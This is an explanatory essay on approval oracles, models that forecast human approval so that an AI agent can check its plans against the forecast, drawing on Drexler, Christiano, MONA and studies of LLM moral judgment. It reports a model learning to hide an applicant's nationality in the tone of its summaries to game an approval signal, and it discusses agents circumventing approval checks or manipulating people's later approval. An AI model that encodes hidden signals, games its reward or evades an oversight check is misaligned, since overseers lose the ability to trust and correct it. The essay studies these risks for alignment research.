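# Oracles That Predict Human Approval, and Whether an AI Agent Can Safely Consult Them

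## What an approval oracle is and who proposed one

An approval oracle is a model whose only function is to predict how people would judge a proposed action. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people would want. Engineers would train the model on a very large body of human writing, and an AI agent would submit its plans to the model before acting on them. Nobody would need to write human values down as rules or a formula.

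Specifying what people want has always been difficult. A system built to maximise a quantity will maximise the one its designers specified, even if they specified it wrongly. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which starts converting all the matter it can reach into them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in an essay for Edge that such a machine may be superb at maximising and still make decisions that any ordinary person would call stupid. An approval oracle is an attempt to predict that ordinary person's reaction so that an agent can use the prediction.

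### One consultation, from proposal to decision

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. For an agent that manages a town's water, the outcome is clean water at the right pressure. Suppose a valve under one district has started to fail, and the agent plans to cut the district's supply from eleven at night until five in the morning so that a crew can replace it.

That plan is the proposal. The agent next writes a description of it that a person could read and judge, covering which streets are affected, for how long and why, and how much warning the residents would get. It sends the oracle a query that contains this description and names a judge, the person or group whose approval the oracle is to forecast. The judge might be the residents of the district, the town council or the water company's chief engineer, and the forecast may differ between them. The oracle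 returns a forecast, such as a probability of 0.90 that a resident would approve. The agent then decides what to do by applying a rule its builder gave it, and the oracle has no part in this decision. A simple rule is to go ahead if the probability is above 0.80, and otherwise to drop the plan or telephone a human.

The oracle estimates P(approve | d, j), the probability that judge j approves given description d. The only information it uses about the town is what d contains. If a resident runs a dialysis machine at home and the description omits this, the 0.90 is the estimated probability that the judge approves a shut-off without being told about the dialysis.

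The expression also leaves out what will actually happen tonight. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that predicting whether people would approve of certain events is different from predicting the events. Suppose the agent's engineering model gives a 95% chance that the water is back by five, and a 5% chance that an old pipe cracks and the district stays dry until noon. Suppose the oracle forecasts 90% approval if all goes well and 20% if the pipe cracks. Weighting these forecasts by the chance of each outcome gives 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865. This is a rough guide, because people may not judge a risky plan by averaging its outcomes. If the engineering model has missed the weak pipe altogether, the figure stays at 0.90, and the error is in the engineering model rather than the oracle. Drexler accepts that models of approval may miss harms nobody foresaw, yet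 still work well on plans whose intended results are objectionable. For example, the oracle would easily predict disapproval of a plan to stop the leak by permanently cutting off the district's water.

### Predictors, tools, oracles and agents

A predictor answers questions with probabilities or expected ratings. An approval oracle is a predictor that takes only one kind of question. It appeals partly because it would seem to have no goals of its own, a hope people have held before.

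In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes its passage on the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky sketches a tool and an agent as short programs that both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person to read, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that in almost all existing software, a programmer can separate the calculating from the executing. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to trick anyone.

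The word "oracle" had a more worrying sense at the time. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky complained that people who discussed oracles tended to picture a system with goals, either locked in a box or carefully designed to want to be helpful. The approval oracle shares the name but is closer to Karnofsky's tool, though narrower, because it only scores the action in the query and does not search for the best one.

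Karnofsky's argument applies less well to an approval oracle, though, because a person using Google Maps can look at the route and pick another, while an approval oracle gives its answers to an agent. Together, the oracle and the agent calculate and then execute, which is Karnofsky's own definition of an agent. Drexler similarly concedes that oracles in general affect the world through the clients who act on their answers, so the line between oracle and agent can blur. Even if the oracle has no goals, then, that is true of only one component of the combined system. Whether it really has none is a separate dispute, and newer proposals such as Scientist AI, a design for a powerful predictor without goals, also depend on the answer.

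### How predicting text yields forecasts of judgment

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text by assigning a probability to each possible word. Nobody labels anything right or wrong at this stage, but much human writing describes what people did and what others thought of it. For example, "furious" is a better guess than "delighted" for the next word in "The company shut off the water without telling anyone, and the neighbours were". A model that has learned how people react to different conduct will guess better than one that has not.

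To get a forecast, an engineer then gives the model the description of the overnight shut-off, asks whether residents approve, and compares the probabilities of the possible answers: p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). Because the model forecasts text, the result tracks what people would say or write more closely than what they would think, and people seldom write to the newspaper about a shut-off that went smoothly.

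*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) gives an early, clear example of a model learning to represent approval without being trained to. The paper trained a model only to predict the text of reviews, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all the units raised this only to 92.9%. Liking a film is very different from approving of a water shut-off, but the mechanism is the same. The model had to represent the reviewer's opinion to predict what the reviewer would write next.

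Larger models contain a richer moral structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. In all seven models without the instruction training, text about each of five foundations was distinguishable from text about social norms. The threshold was low (a score above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance), so the signal is faint in places. Later training rearranged this structure but did not create it. This matters for the proposal because it means the structure comes from the writing the models learned from, not from a company training them to behave well.

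Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads (small components that carry information between words) that change a model's answer to prompts such as whether stealing medicine for a dying child is "justified" or "wrong". In all 14 models they tested, the heads that mattered for moral questions were also used for every other kind of normative judgment they tried. Removing those heads took away 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios on a standard ethics benchmark, while removing ten heads chosen at random took away 1 to 3%. This is mostly good news for an approval oracle, since residents may object to a shut-off because it is unfair, because it breaks the town's by-laws or because it is rude. It also suggests that the query should specify which standard the judge is applying.

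*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the arrangement of moral categories inside the models reflected the statistics of the training text. It found no sign of the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, though the test was too small to rule that grouping out. When faced with dilemmas, the models represented the conflict rather than a settled verdict. The valve repair is a mild dilemma because it benefits the whole town but burdens one district. If a model represents only the conflict, the wording of the query may strongly influence the verdict it gives.

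It seems possible to elicit moral verdicts from a model without asking people to supply them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which uses the model itself to search for the most coherent set of labels. The method outperformed both the raw models and their chatbot versions on two collections of moral judgments. Models trained on these labels did at least as well as models trained on human labels. This is strong evidence that the information was already in the models, but weaker evidence about any particular town, because a coherent set of judgments may not be the one its residents hold.

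### Russell, Drexler and the arrival of GPT-3

In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches behaviour and infers the goal behind it. For example, a household robot that sees its owner grind beans every morning infers that coffee matters to the owner. Russell said books, films and the web would widen the evidence enormously, since they record "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Language models could not make much use of that written record until years later.

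Russell's Edge essay adds that the record contains both human actions and "our attitudes to those actions". Behaviour alone is poor evidence of what people approve of because, as Russell says, people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. For example, many smokers write that they wish they didn't smoke, which a robot would not learn from watching them smoke. Russell wanted machines to explore our literature and history, and to talk with us at length, before taking any serious action. This is close to a consultation, except that the machine Russell describes does both the reading and the acting.

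Drexler proposed having a separate component read what people have written. *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that very capable AI could take the form of many task-focused services, with agents as one product among others and no need for a single all-purpose agent at the centre. One section proposes that machine learning could produce "predictive models of human approval". Drexler quotes Russell's remark that nearly everything ever written is about "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it". The suggested training material includes news, history, court records, advice columns, sitcoms, tweets and moral philosophy. Drexler also wanted a public contest to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, so that developers could train the models on situations nobody had yet written about.

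The breadth of that list is much of the attraction. Someone writing rules for the water agent would have to think of hospitals, dialysis, religious festivals and fire hydrants, and would forget something. Centuries of complaints, verdicts and letters to the editor probably cover most of these cases. Drexler thought explicit rules and direct instruction were inadequate for such tasks. He expected models of approval to supply common-sense defaults and to constrain both long-term plans and immediate actions. The models could also give Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action an overseer would rate most highly, a first guess about approval in unfamiliar situations. Drexler added that predictive models "are not themselves rational agents", so building one need not introduce the dangers of agents.

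Drexler writes that criteria for approval may be straightforward for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. People differ in what they prefer, and they also approve or disapprove of one another's preferences, so a model for wide use would have to represent both. Drexler's remedy for an imperfect model is to ask people. A model should be better at predicting that people would be concerned about something than at predicting whether they would approve, so the agent should stop and ask when it expects concern but is unsure of approval. The water agent would go ahead with a shut-off on an ordinary Tuesday but ask the council about one on the night of a festival.

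OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 prompted a more literal version of the proposal. Since GPT-3 could imitate many kinds of writer, the idea was to have an agent poll a simulated human, or a panel of them, about each action it was considering. Polling might not find the best action, but it should rule out catastrophic ones like those in the paper-clip story. People also wouldn't have to agree on a formal theory of ethics, which may be impossible.

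Critics replied that few people who worry about paper clips doubt that a capable machine could work out what humans want. They doubt that anyone knows how to make it care. (The same disagreement came back, with more participants, over whether GPT-4's grasp of human values had made alignment easier.) The objection is a good one against an agent that can ignore what it knows about human judgment. It is less decisive against a separate oracle, if the engineers have ensured that no order reaches the valve without a forecast above 0.80. Whether that arrangement is safe depends on whether the agent can get around the check, not on whether it cares what humans want.

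### Too many actions to review

When Drexler wrote, asking a person was the obvious alternative to asking a model, but this is no longer practical for many agents. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to request permission for individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers had to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and users approved 97% of the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic began handing these decisions on most of its plans to an automated classifier that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones.

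Such a classifier is a guardrail, a component that checks an agent's proposed action before it is carried out and can stop it. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It is not an approval oracle, because it doesn't predict anyone's opinion, but it runs at the same point where an approval oracle would. It is used because people could not keep up with reviewing proposed actions themselves.

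Anthropic's figures also show a risk in training an oracle on human approvals. A predictor that returned "approve" for every prompt would have been right 97% of the time, but useless. Anthropic suspects that many users were clicking by reflex. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of that gap must come from the difference between a plan and a single command, but some probably comes from people reading the plan. An oracle trained on the clicks would approve the water agent's shut-off, though one trained on the responses to plans might well reject it.

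## Whose approval is predicted, and under what conditions

"Would people approve?" is not yet a question with an answer. It leaves open which people, what they know about the action, and when someone asks them. An approval oracle can return a meaningful number only after the person writing the query has settled these things. The forecast is

F = E[R | H, d(a), c]

where a is the action, d(a) is the description of it, and H is the judge. R is the rating H gives, from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the ratings H might give, weighted by their probabilities. The conditions c cover everything else that affects the rating: how long H has to think, what H already knows, whether the outcome is in yet, and how the question is worded. If H can only answer yes (1) or no (0), F is simply the probability of a yes, which is the P(approve | d, j) of the previous section with the conditions made explicit.

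### Five forecasts for one shut-off

Take the water agent's overnight shut-off again. The figures below are invented, but differences of this kind are easy to imagine.

| Judge and conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Residents tonight, told only the streets and the hours | 0.55 |
| Residents tonight, also told that the valve is failing | 0.90 |
| Residents a year later, when they know how the night went | 0.94 |
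| The water company's engineers, with a map of the pipes | 0.60 |
| A typical online commenter who has seen a headline | 0.30 |

The plan is the same in all five queries, but with a cut-off of 0.80, the agent goes ahead only if its builder chose informed residents as the judge, whether they judge it tonight or in a year. With the other three queries, it drops the plan or calls someone.

Telling residents the reason changes only the description, d, and raises the forecast from 0.55 to 0.90. The agent writes d, so it has a lot of influence over the forecast even if everything it writes is true.

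The engineers are less keen than the informed residents because they can see an old pipe beside the valve and want to inspect it first. This is a disagreement about facts, and telling the residents about the pipe might end it. But the engineers may know less than the residents about what it is like to have a newborn and no water at three in the morning, so they are not simply better-informed residents.

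The online commenter matters because a builder could end up with this judge by accident. If a query doesn't specify whose approval to predict, a language model will probably draw on the views of people who write about water companies, who aren't representative of the people who drink the water.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. New York City charges drivers to enter the most congested part of Manhattan, and CBS News' *6 in 10 say they want NYC congestion pricing to continue* reports a poll on the charge. Despite the headline figure, only 27% of people across the state supported the charge, while 47% opposed it. Some of the gap may come from who was counted in each figure, but people can also oppose a charge and still not want the government to scrap it once it is running. An oracle could predict both answers correctly, so an agent deciding whether to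 end the charge would need to know which question the prediction answered.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) proposed a fairly precise query, years before any model could answer it. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

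Hugh does not actually rate anything, so one Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, and can judge very small steps. In chess, for example, Hugh might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move. Christiano thought many small, carefully considered judgments could produce a system much smarter than Hugh.

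In 2014, Christiano sketched this as a program that relies on a hypothetical question-answering system, which can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary English. For each action a, the program uses the system to estimate how Hugh would answer the question "on a scale from 0 to 1, how good is the action a?" if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to think. It then takes the action with the highest expected answer. Language models are now fairly close to the system Christiano described.

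Christiano's question specifies most of the formula. H is Hugh, R is a number from 0 to 1, and c includes a few hours of thought. Replacing Hugh with a wiser overseer only requires changing some words. The question leaves the description open because it stipulates that Hugh understands the situation. A real query has to contain a description that would give Hugh that understanding, and writing one may be the hardest part. Christiano does suggest giving Hugh enough time and resources to work out what Arthur is thinking and why.

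Christiano also considered a harder case in which the machine, Arthur, shares no language with its programmers and has to learn from examples. Hugh occasionally rates something Arthur did, and Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating, assuming Hugh rates it. Christiano thought this was promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of his decisions. If Hugh is a poor chess player who rates whole moves, Arthur will play the moves Hugh likes and will lose. Christiano accepted this limit partly because he expected such an agent's mistakes to be mild, but whether they are mild depends on how the agent uses its forecasts.

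Arthur's only aim is to take the most approved action. The water agent has its own aim, makes its own plans for achieving it, and consults the forecast only to decide whether a plan goes ahead. The difference between 0.90 and 0.91 can decide what Arthur does, but it doesn't affect an agent that goes ahead with anything above 0.80. The water agent can also use a plan that no resident could have thought of, as long as residents would accept it after reading the description. However, unlike Arthur, it has a goal that a low forecast can frustrate.

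### The bridge

Even with the right judge and a good description, a badly chosen rating scale can make an agent reckless. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

Suppose the alternative is a detour. If the bridge is sound, which has a probability of 0.99, Hugh will rate crossing 1 and the detour 0. If it is going to collapse, he will rate them the other way round. The expected ratings are

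crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur therefore crosses. The rating depends only on which action was best, not on how much worse the other one was, so he loses as many points for being killed as for wasting twenty minutes. Under this rule he would cross any bridge that was more likely to hold than to fall.

Christiano gives two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to give a rating of 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. Arthur did not know the bridge was safe, so the detour gets 1 and crossing gets 0, even if the bridge holds. For an oracle, this means c must specify what the judge is allowed to take into account.

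The other remedy is for the ratings to reflect how good or bad the results are. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, the detour 0.9 and a collapse −100. Crossing is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. This works, but it is awkward on a scale from 0 to 1, because allowing for disasters leaves very little room for everything else. Rescaled, the detour is worth about 0.999 and the gamble on the bridge about 0.990, so an oracle whose forecasts were off by 0.01 could easily rank them in the wrong order.

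The same mistake is easy to make with an approval oracle. "Will Hugh say that crossing was the right choice?" sounds like a sensible query, and the correct answer is 99%, well above the water agent's cut-off of 0.80.

### Before or after the outcome

Hugh's extra knowledge causes the trouble on the bridge, but judges who know too little are also a problem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with a chatbot's help. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Shoppers rated the service out of 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and all the shoppers rated the service again.

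The researchers had trained one chatbot on ratings given before the outcome was known and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The first chatbot's average rating fell from 3.74 before buyers knew the outcome to 2.65 afterward, and its regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%. The second chatbot's average went from 3.69 to 3.71, and its regret rate was 23%. The immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so an oracle that predicted them perfectly could not have shown which one gave better advice.

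This is a strong argument for predicting hindsight approval, the approval people will give once they know how things turned out. An oracle consulted before the action cannot see the outcome either, so it has to average over the possibilities:

F = Σ P(o | a) × E[R | H, d(a), o]

where o ranges over the possible outcomes. The earlier figure of 0.865 for the shut-off, which allowed for the old pipe cracking, was a forecast of this kind for the following morning. The 0.94 for a year later assumes that tempers have cooled: 97% approval if the night went well and 40% if the pipe cracked, so 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94. Hindsight forecasts therefore require predictions about pipes as well as about people. It seems best to take the first from an engineering model and only the second from the oracle.

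In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) models a judge's rating as an estimate of how much good was done, r = E[U | e, a, o], where U is the value of what happened, a is the action, o is what the judge observes of the world, and e is any further information the judge has about how to rate. If o reveals the value of what happened, the estimate no longer depends on a, so a careful crew and a reckless but lucky one would get the same rating as long as the water was back by five. If the judge sees only the action, the rating depends on what the judge expects the action to lead to. Christiano's 2014 essay includes hindsight among the resources a hypothetical Hugh might have, but Oesterheld takes a comment Christiano made elsewhere to mean that the overseer must look only at the action.

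Experimental evidence now supports that stricter view. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present a training method, developed at Google DeepMind, that they regard as a formal version of an idea similar to Christiano's. The method rewards each step an agent takes according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, and never according to what happens afterwards.

In one of their tests, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. When an overseer judged only the rewritten text, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then based approval on the result of passing the text to a frozen copy of the decision-maker.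 The model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. The summaries earned approval because they produced the right result, even though nobody had approved of the signaling itself.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves steps that would help them do it.
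2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be, assuming the agent carries on.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety benefit.

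An approval oracle is probably similar to a prediction market, and the paper's warning about markets applies to it. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the score was undeserved. Similarly, an oracle predicting what residents will say in a year could rate a harmful plan highly because residents will never trace the harm to it.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The shoppers lacked a simple fact that the outcome revealed, whereas in the loan test, training pushed the model towards anything that improved the outcome score. Hindsight forecasts therefore look useful for blocking plans that people would come to regret, but much more dangerous as a quantity for an agent to maximise.

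### When the action changes the judge

Residents may judge an action differently a year later because the action has changed them. Stockholm introduced a charge for driving into the city in 2006, at first as a trial. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the small Green party forced the trial through despite public opposition, traffic jams shrank enormously and opinion shifted quickly. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher in Stockholm, found that the public went from two-thirds against the charges to more than two-thirds in favour over the following years. An accurate oracle consulted in 2005 would have predicted disapproval from residents at the time and approval from the same residents a few years later.

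Eliasson found that neither self-interest nor belief in the charge's effectiveness could explain the shift in attitudes. This weakens the case for preferring people's later view on the grounds that they had learned the charge worked. People also reported much smaller changes in their attitudes than had taken place, so a model that learns from what people write about themselves may underestimate how much their support will grow.

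There is also no obvious date on which to ask people whether they approve. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, which covers Stockholm and Gothenburg, reports that support rose after the charges began and then fell slightly after the cities revised them. Approval "in hindsight" could therefore mean approval before or after that revision.

A later proposal for aligning AI nevertheless relies on hindsight. It would use a predictor to identify the action people will consider best when they look back, and have the agent take that action. The proposal argues that this judgment will usually be close to the truth, and that following it is no less safe than letting people make the decisions themselves. It also acknowledges the main problem, which is that an action could manipulate people into judging in hindsight that it was right.

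One response is to have people judge a plan as they are now, before it has affected them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) takes this idea from the researcher Abram Demski. Hugh as he is today would give a plan to brainwash him a terrible rating, even though the brainwashed Hugh would be delighted with it. The essay compares this to Alex, who admires Hugh for his honesty. Alex is put off lying by imagining what Hugh would think of the lie now, even though it might well win Hugh's praise later.

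According to the essay, one drawback is that an AI might need billions or trillions of these judgments, so a learned substitute has to stand in for Hugh and will sometimes differ from him. Another is that the present-day Hugh can't rate a plan that relies on science he has never heard of.

Judging by present opinion would have ruled out the Stockholm charge, while judging by later opinion would allow it and possibly the brainwashing too, since both turn opponents into supporters. The two differ in how people change their minds, and current residents can have an opinion about that. An agent could ask whether they would accept a trial followed by a referendum, even if they expected to vote against the charge. Many people who would agree to that would object to a secret campaign to change their minds.

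### More time to think

Idealised approval is the approval a judge would give with more information, time or reflection. It is attractive because people's quick reactions are often poor. Philosophers have also long used it to explain what value is.

Christiano worried that long reflection might change the person who does it. Someone who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. Their verdict on the water supply could then be very strange. Christiano preferred to ask what he would say after a few hours, perhaps sitting at his desk "under completely normal conditions". A few hours leave little time for unanticipated thoughts, and his verdict would also be much easier to predict. He expected more powerful overseers to come later, in small steps, each with help from the assistants available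 by then.

Another advantage of predicting what residents would say after a few hours of reflection is that the water company can check the forecast. It could pay thirty residents to spend an afternoon with the plans and an engineer, then compare their ratings with the forecast. It can check a forecast of tonight's approval with a telephone poll, and a forecast of next year's approval by waiting. Nobody can check a forecast of what residents would say after a thousand years of reflection, and no such judgments exist for a model to learn from. There is therefore very little reason to trust that forecast, even though it may look just like the others.

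### When the judges disagree

Hugh is one person, but a town has thousands of residents. Suppose that during a drought the agent plans to keep up the water pressure in the lower town by cutting off the hill's water from six until nine every evening all summer. All 6,000 residents of the lower town would approve and all 4,000 on the hill would object, so the average approval is 0.60.

Suppose the agent instead plans to rotate the cuts among all the districts. Nobody much likes this, but each resident has a 60% chance of approving, so the average is again 0.60. An agent that looks only at the average cannot tell a plan that mildly bothers everyone from one that puts the whole burden on the hill.

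Asking for ratings rather than a yes or no helps. Suppose 0.5 means that a resident doesn't mind either way. The 60% of residents who live in the lower town gain a little from the plan to cut off the hill and rate it 0.6, while the 40% on the hill rate it 0.05. The average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38, which is below 0.5 even though a majority supports the plan. This assumes that one person's 0.05 means the same as another's, which is hard to establish because some people give low ratings to everything.

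The agent could instead ask for a separate forecast for each district and act on the lowest. The forecast for the hill is 0, so this rule blocks the plan. The rule also protects smaller groups, but only if someone lists them, and the resident with a dialysis machine would have to be listed as a group of one. If the builder lists enough groups, at least one will object to almost every plan, and the rule will block even valve repairs.

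Another option is to forecast the decision of an institution, in this case the town council. The advantage is that the town has already agreed to let the council settle such disputes. But if three of the five councillors represent the lower town and vote as their residents wish, the plan passes three to two and the forecast is close to 1. The agent now has forecasts of 0, 0.38, 0.60 and nearly 1 for the same plan, even though none of them involves a mistake about what anybody thinks.

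The people most burdened by a decision may support it more than others do, so giving their views the most weight does not always give more weight to objections. Figures published by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, show that 27% of voters across New York State supported the congestion charge, compared with 66% of adults who drove into the charging zone at least a few times a week. These drivers pay the charge most often, though they also get the most use out of the emptier roads. An oracle that perfectly predicted the views of the state's voters would have been badly wrong about these drivers.

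## How well language models forecast human judgments of actions

Even when a builder has chosen the judge and worded the query carefully, the forecast can be wrong. The oracle might get the average wrong and predict that 90% of residents will approve of a plan when only 70% would. It might get the average rating of 0.5 right but the spread of opinion wrong, and predict that everyone will be indifferent when half the town is delighted and the other half is furious. Or the agent might propose something unlike anything in the oracle's training text, so that the forecast rests on loose analogies.

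Researchers have thoroughly tested how well language models match people's average judgments of actions. They have tested somewhat less thoroughly how well models match the spread of opinion, and have hardly tested models on unfamiliar actions. In many experiments, they ask a model for its own verdict and compare it with people's verdicts. Predicting what people will say is a slightly different task, so these experiments are only a rough guide to how well an approval oracle would do.

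### Average judgments in the United States

Models are best at predicting what Americans on average think of everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combine a behaviour with a setting, such as laughing at a job interview. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any of the 555 participants had.

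The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the participants were giving their own opinions rather than predicting the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may know that most people disapprove of it. Still, a company that would otherwise telephone one person would probably learn more about average opinion from the model.

Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. It estimated 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. The researchers suggest that people had hymns and prayers in mind, while the model's low estimate would suit someone reading alone during the service. Three newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to err in the same direction as GPT-4.5 and each other, and their errors correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Averaging answers from several companies' models would so remove only some of the error.

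Models also do well on more serious moral questions. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate 144 moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the average human ratings, but were typically off by about 1 point, an eighth of the scale. Qwen-3-32B, an open model, was typically off by about 0.75 points, even though its correlation was no higher.

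For an agent with a fixed cut-off, the size of the error matters more than the correlation. Suppose people's approval of three plans is 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, and the oracle forecasts 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The forecasts correlate perfectly with actual approval, but an agent with a cut-off of 0.80 would go ahead with two plans that it should have dropped. An agent that only needed to pick the most popular plan would still choose correctly.

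Language models quickly got better at predicting human moral judgments. In 2020, they could only partly predict the judgments in the ETHICS dataset, which covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. A year later, another team built Delphi, a model trained specifically to judge everyday situations. By 2023, such training seemed less necessary, because GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios closely tracked published human ratings. But when Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4 and three other models, how well the models agreed with people varied from one experiment to the next.

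Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a more critical comparison, in which 940 people rated 60 situations. The ratings of two OpenAI models correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good actions too favourably and bad ones too harshly. Some gap is inevitable, as Dillion and colleagues point out. When they split their own human sample in two, the halves differed by 0.23 points on average, but the typical errors of GPT-5 and Qwen were roughly three or four times as large.

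### How much a larger model helps

Larger models do better, though the improvement is slow. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The models had between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

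The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as whether the people in danger were young or old, how many there were, and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a model's choices, which gives nine numbers, m₁ to m₉. The human choices give nine corresponding numbers, h₁ to h₉. The distance between the model and people is then

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

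A model with a distance of 0 would give every factor exactly the weight that people give it on average.

The Spearman correlation between size and distance, which compares only the order of the models on each measure, was −0.73, so larger models were usually closer to people. The curve that fitted best was

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, which is a reduction of 21%. Halving the distance would take a model about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times larger. Across the whole range of sizes in the experiment, the curve predicts a reduction of only 56%.

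The curve also leaves half of the variance in the logarithm of distance unexplained, so one model can be much closer to people than another of the same size. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer, especially if they were small. Release date made no difference after Takemoto controlled for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend would be hard to see. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, because the companies do not publish them.

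If the same curve held for approval forecasts, which nobody has shown, making an oracle ten times larger would reduce a typical error of 0.10 only to about 0.08. A builder would probably gain more by collecting local data. Takemoto also compared each model only with the average across all participants, so a model could score perfectly and still be wrong about every country.

### The same verdict for different reasons

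A model can also judge an action as people do but attribute different motives to the person who took it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used versions of a story in which a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales, and the researchers asked five models to do the same.

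In the smaller group, people rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher when the physician reported the fraud, and all five models rated it 0.62 to 2.61 points higher. People's ratings of how much the physician cared about helping others barely changed (−0.01), but the models' ratings of that motive rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in the physician who reported the fraud, by 0.66 points, while the models mostly did not.

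An oracle only has to predict the verdict, so it may not matter if it is wrong about the motives in this story, but it could matter if the physician had a long-standing grudge against the colleague who sent the bills. People thought less of a physician whom they saw as wanting to harm a colleague, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. Those four models would probably overestimate how much people approve of a whistleblower with a grudge, even though they did well on the original story.

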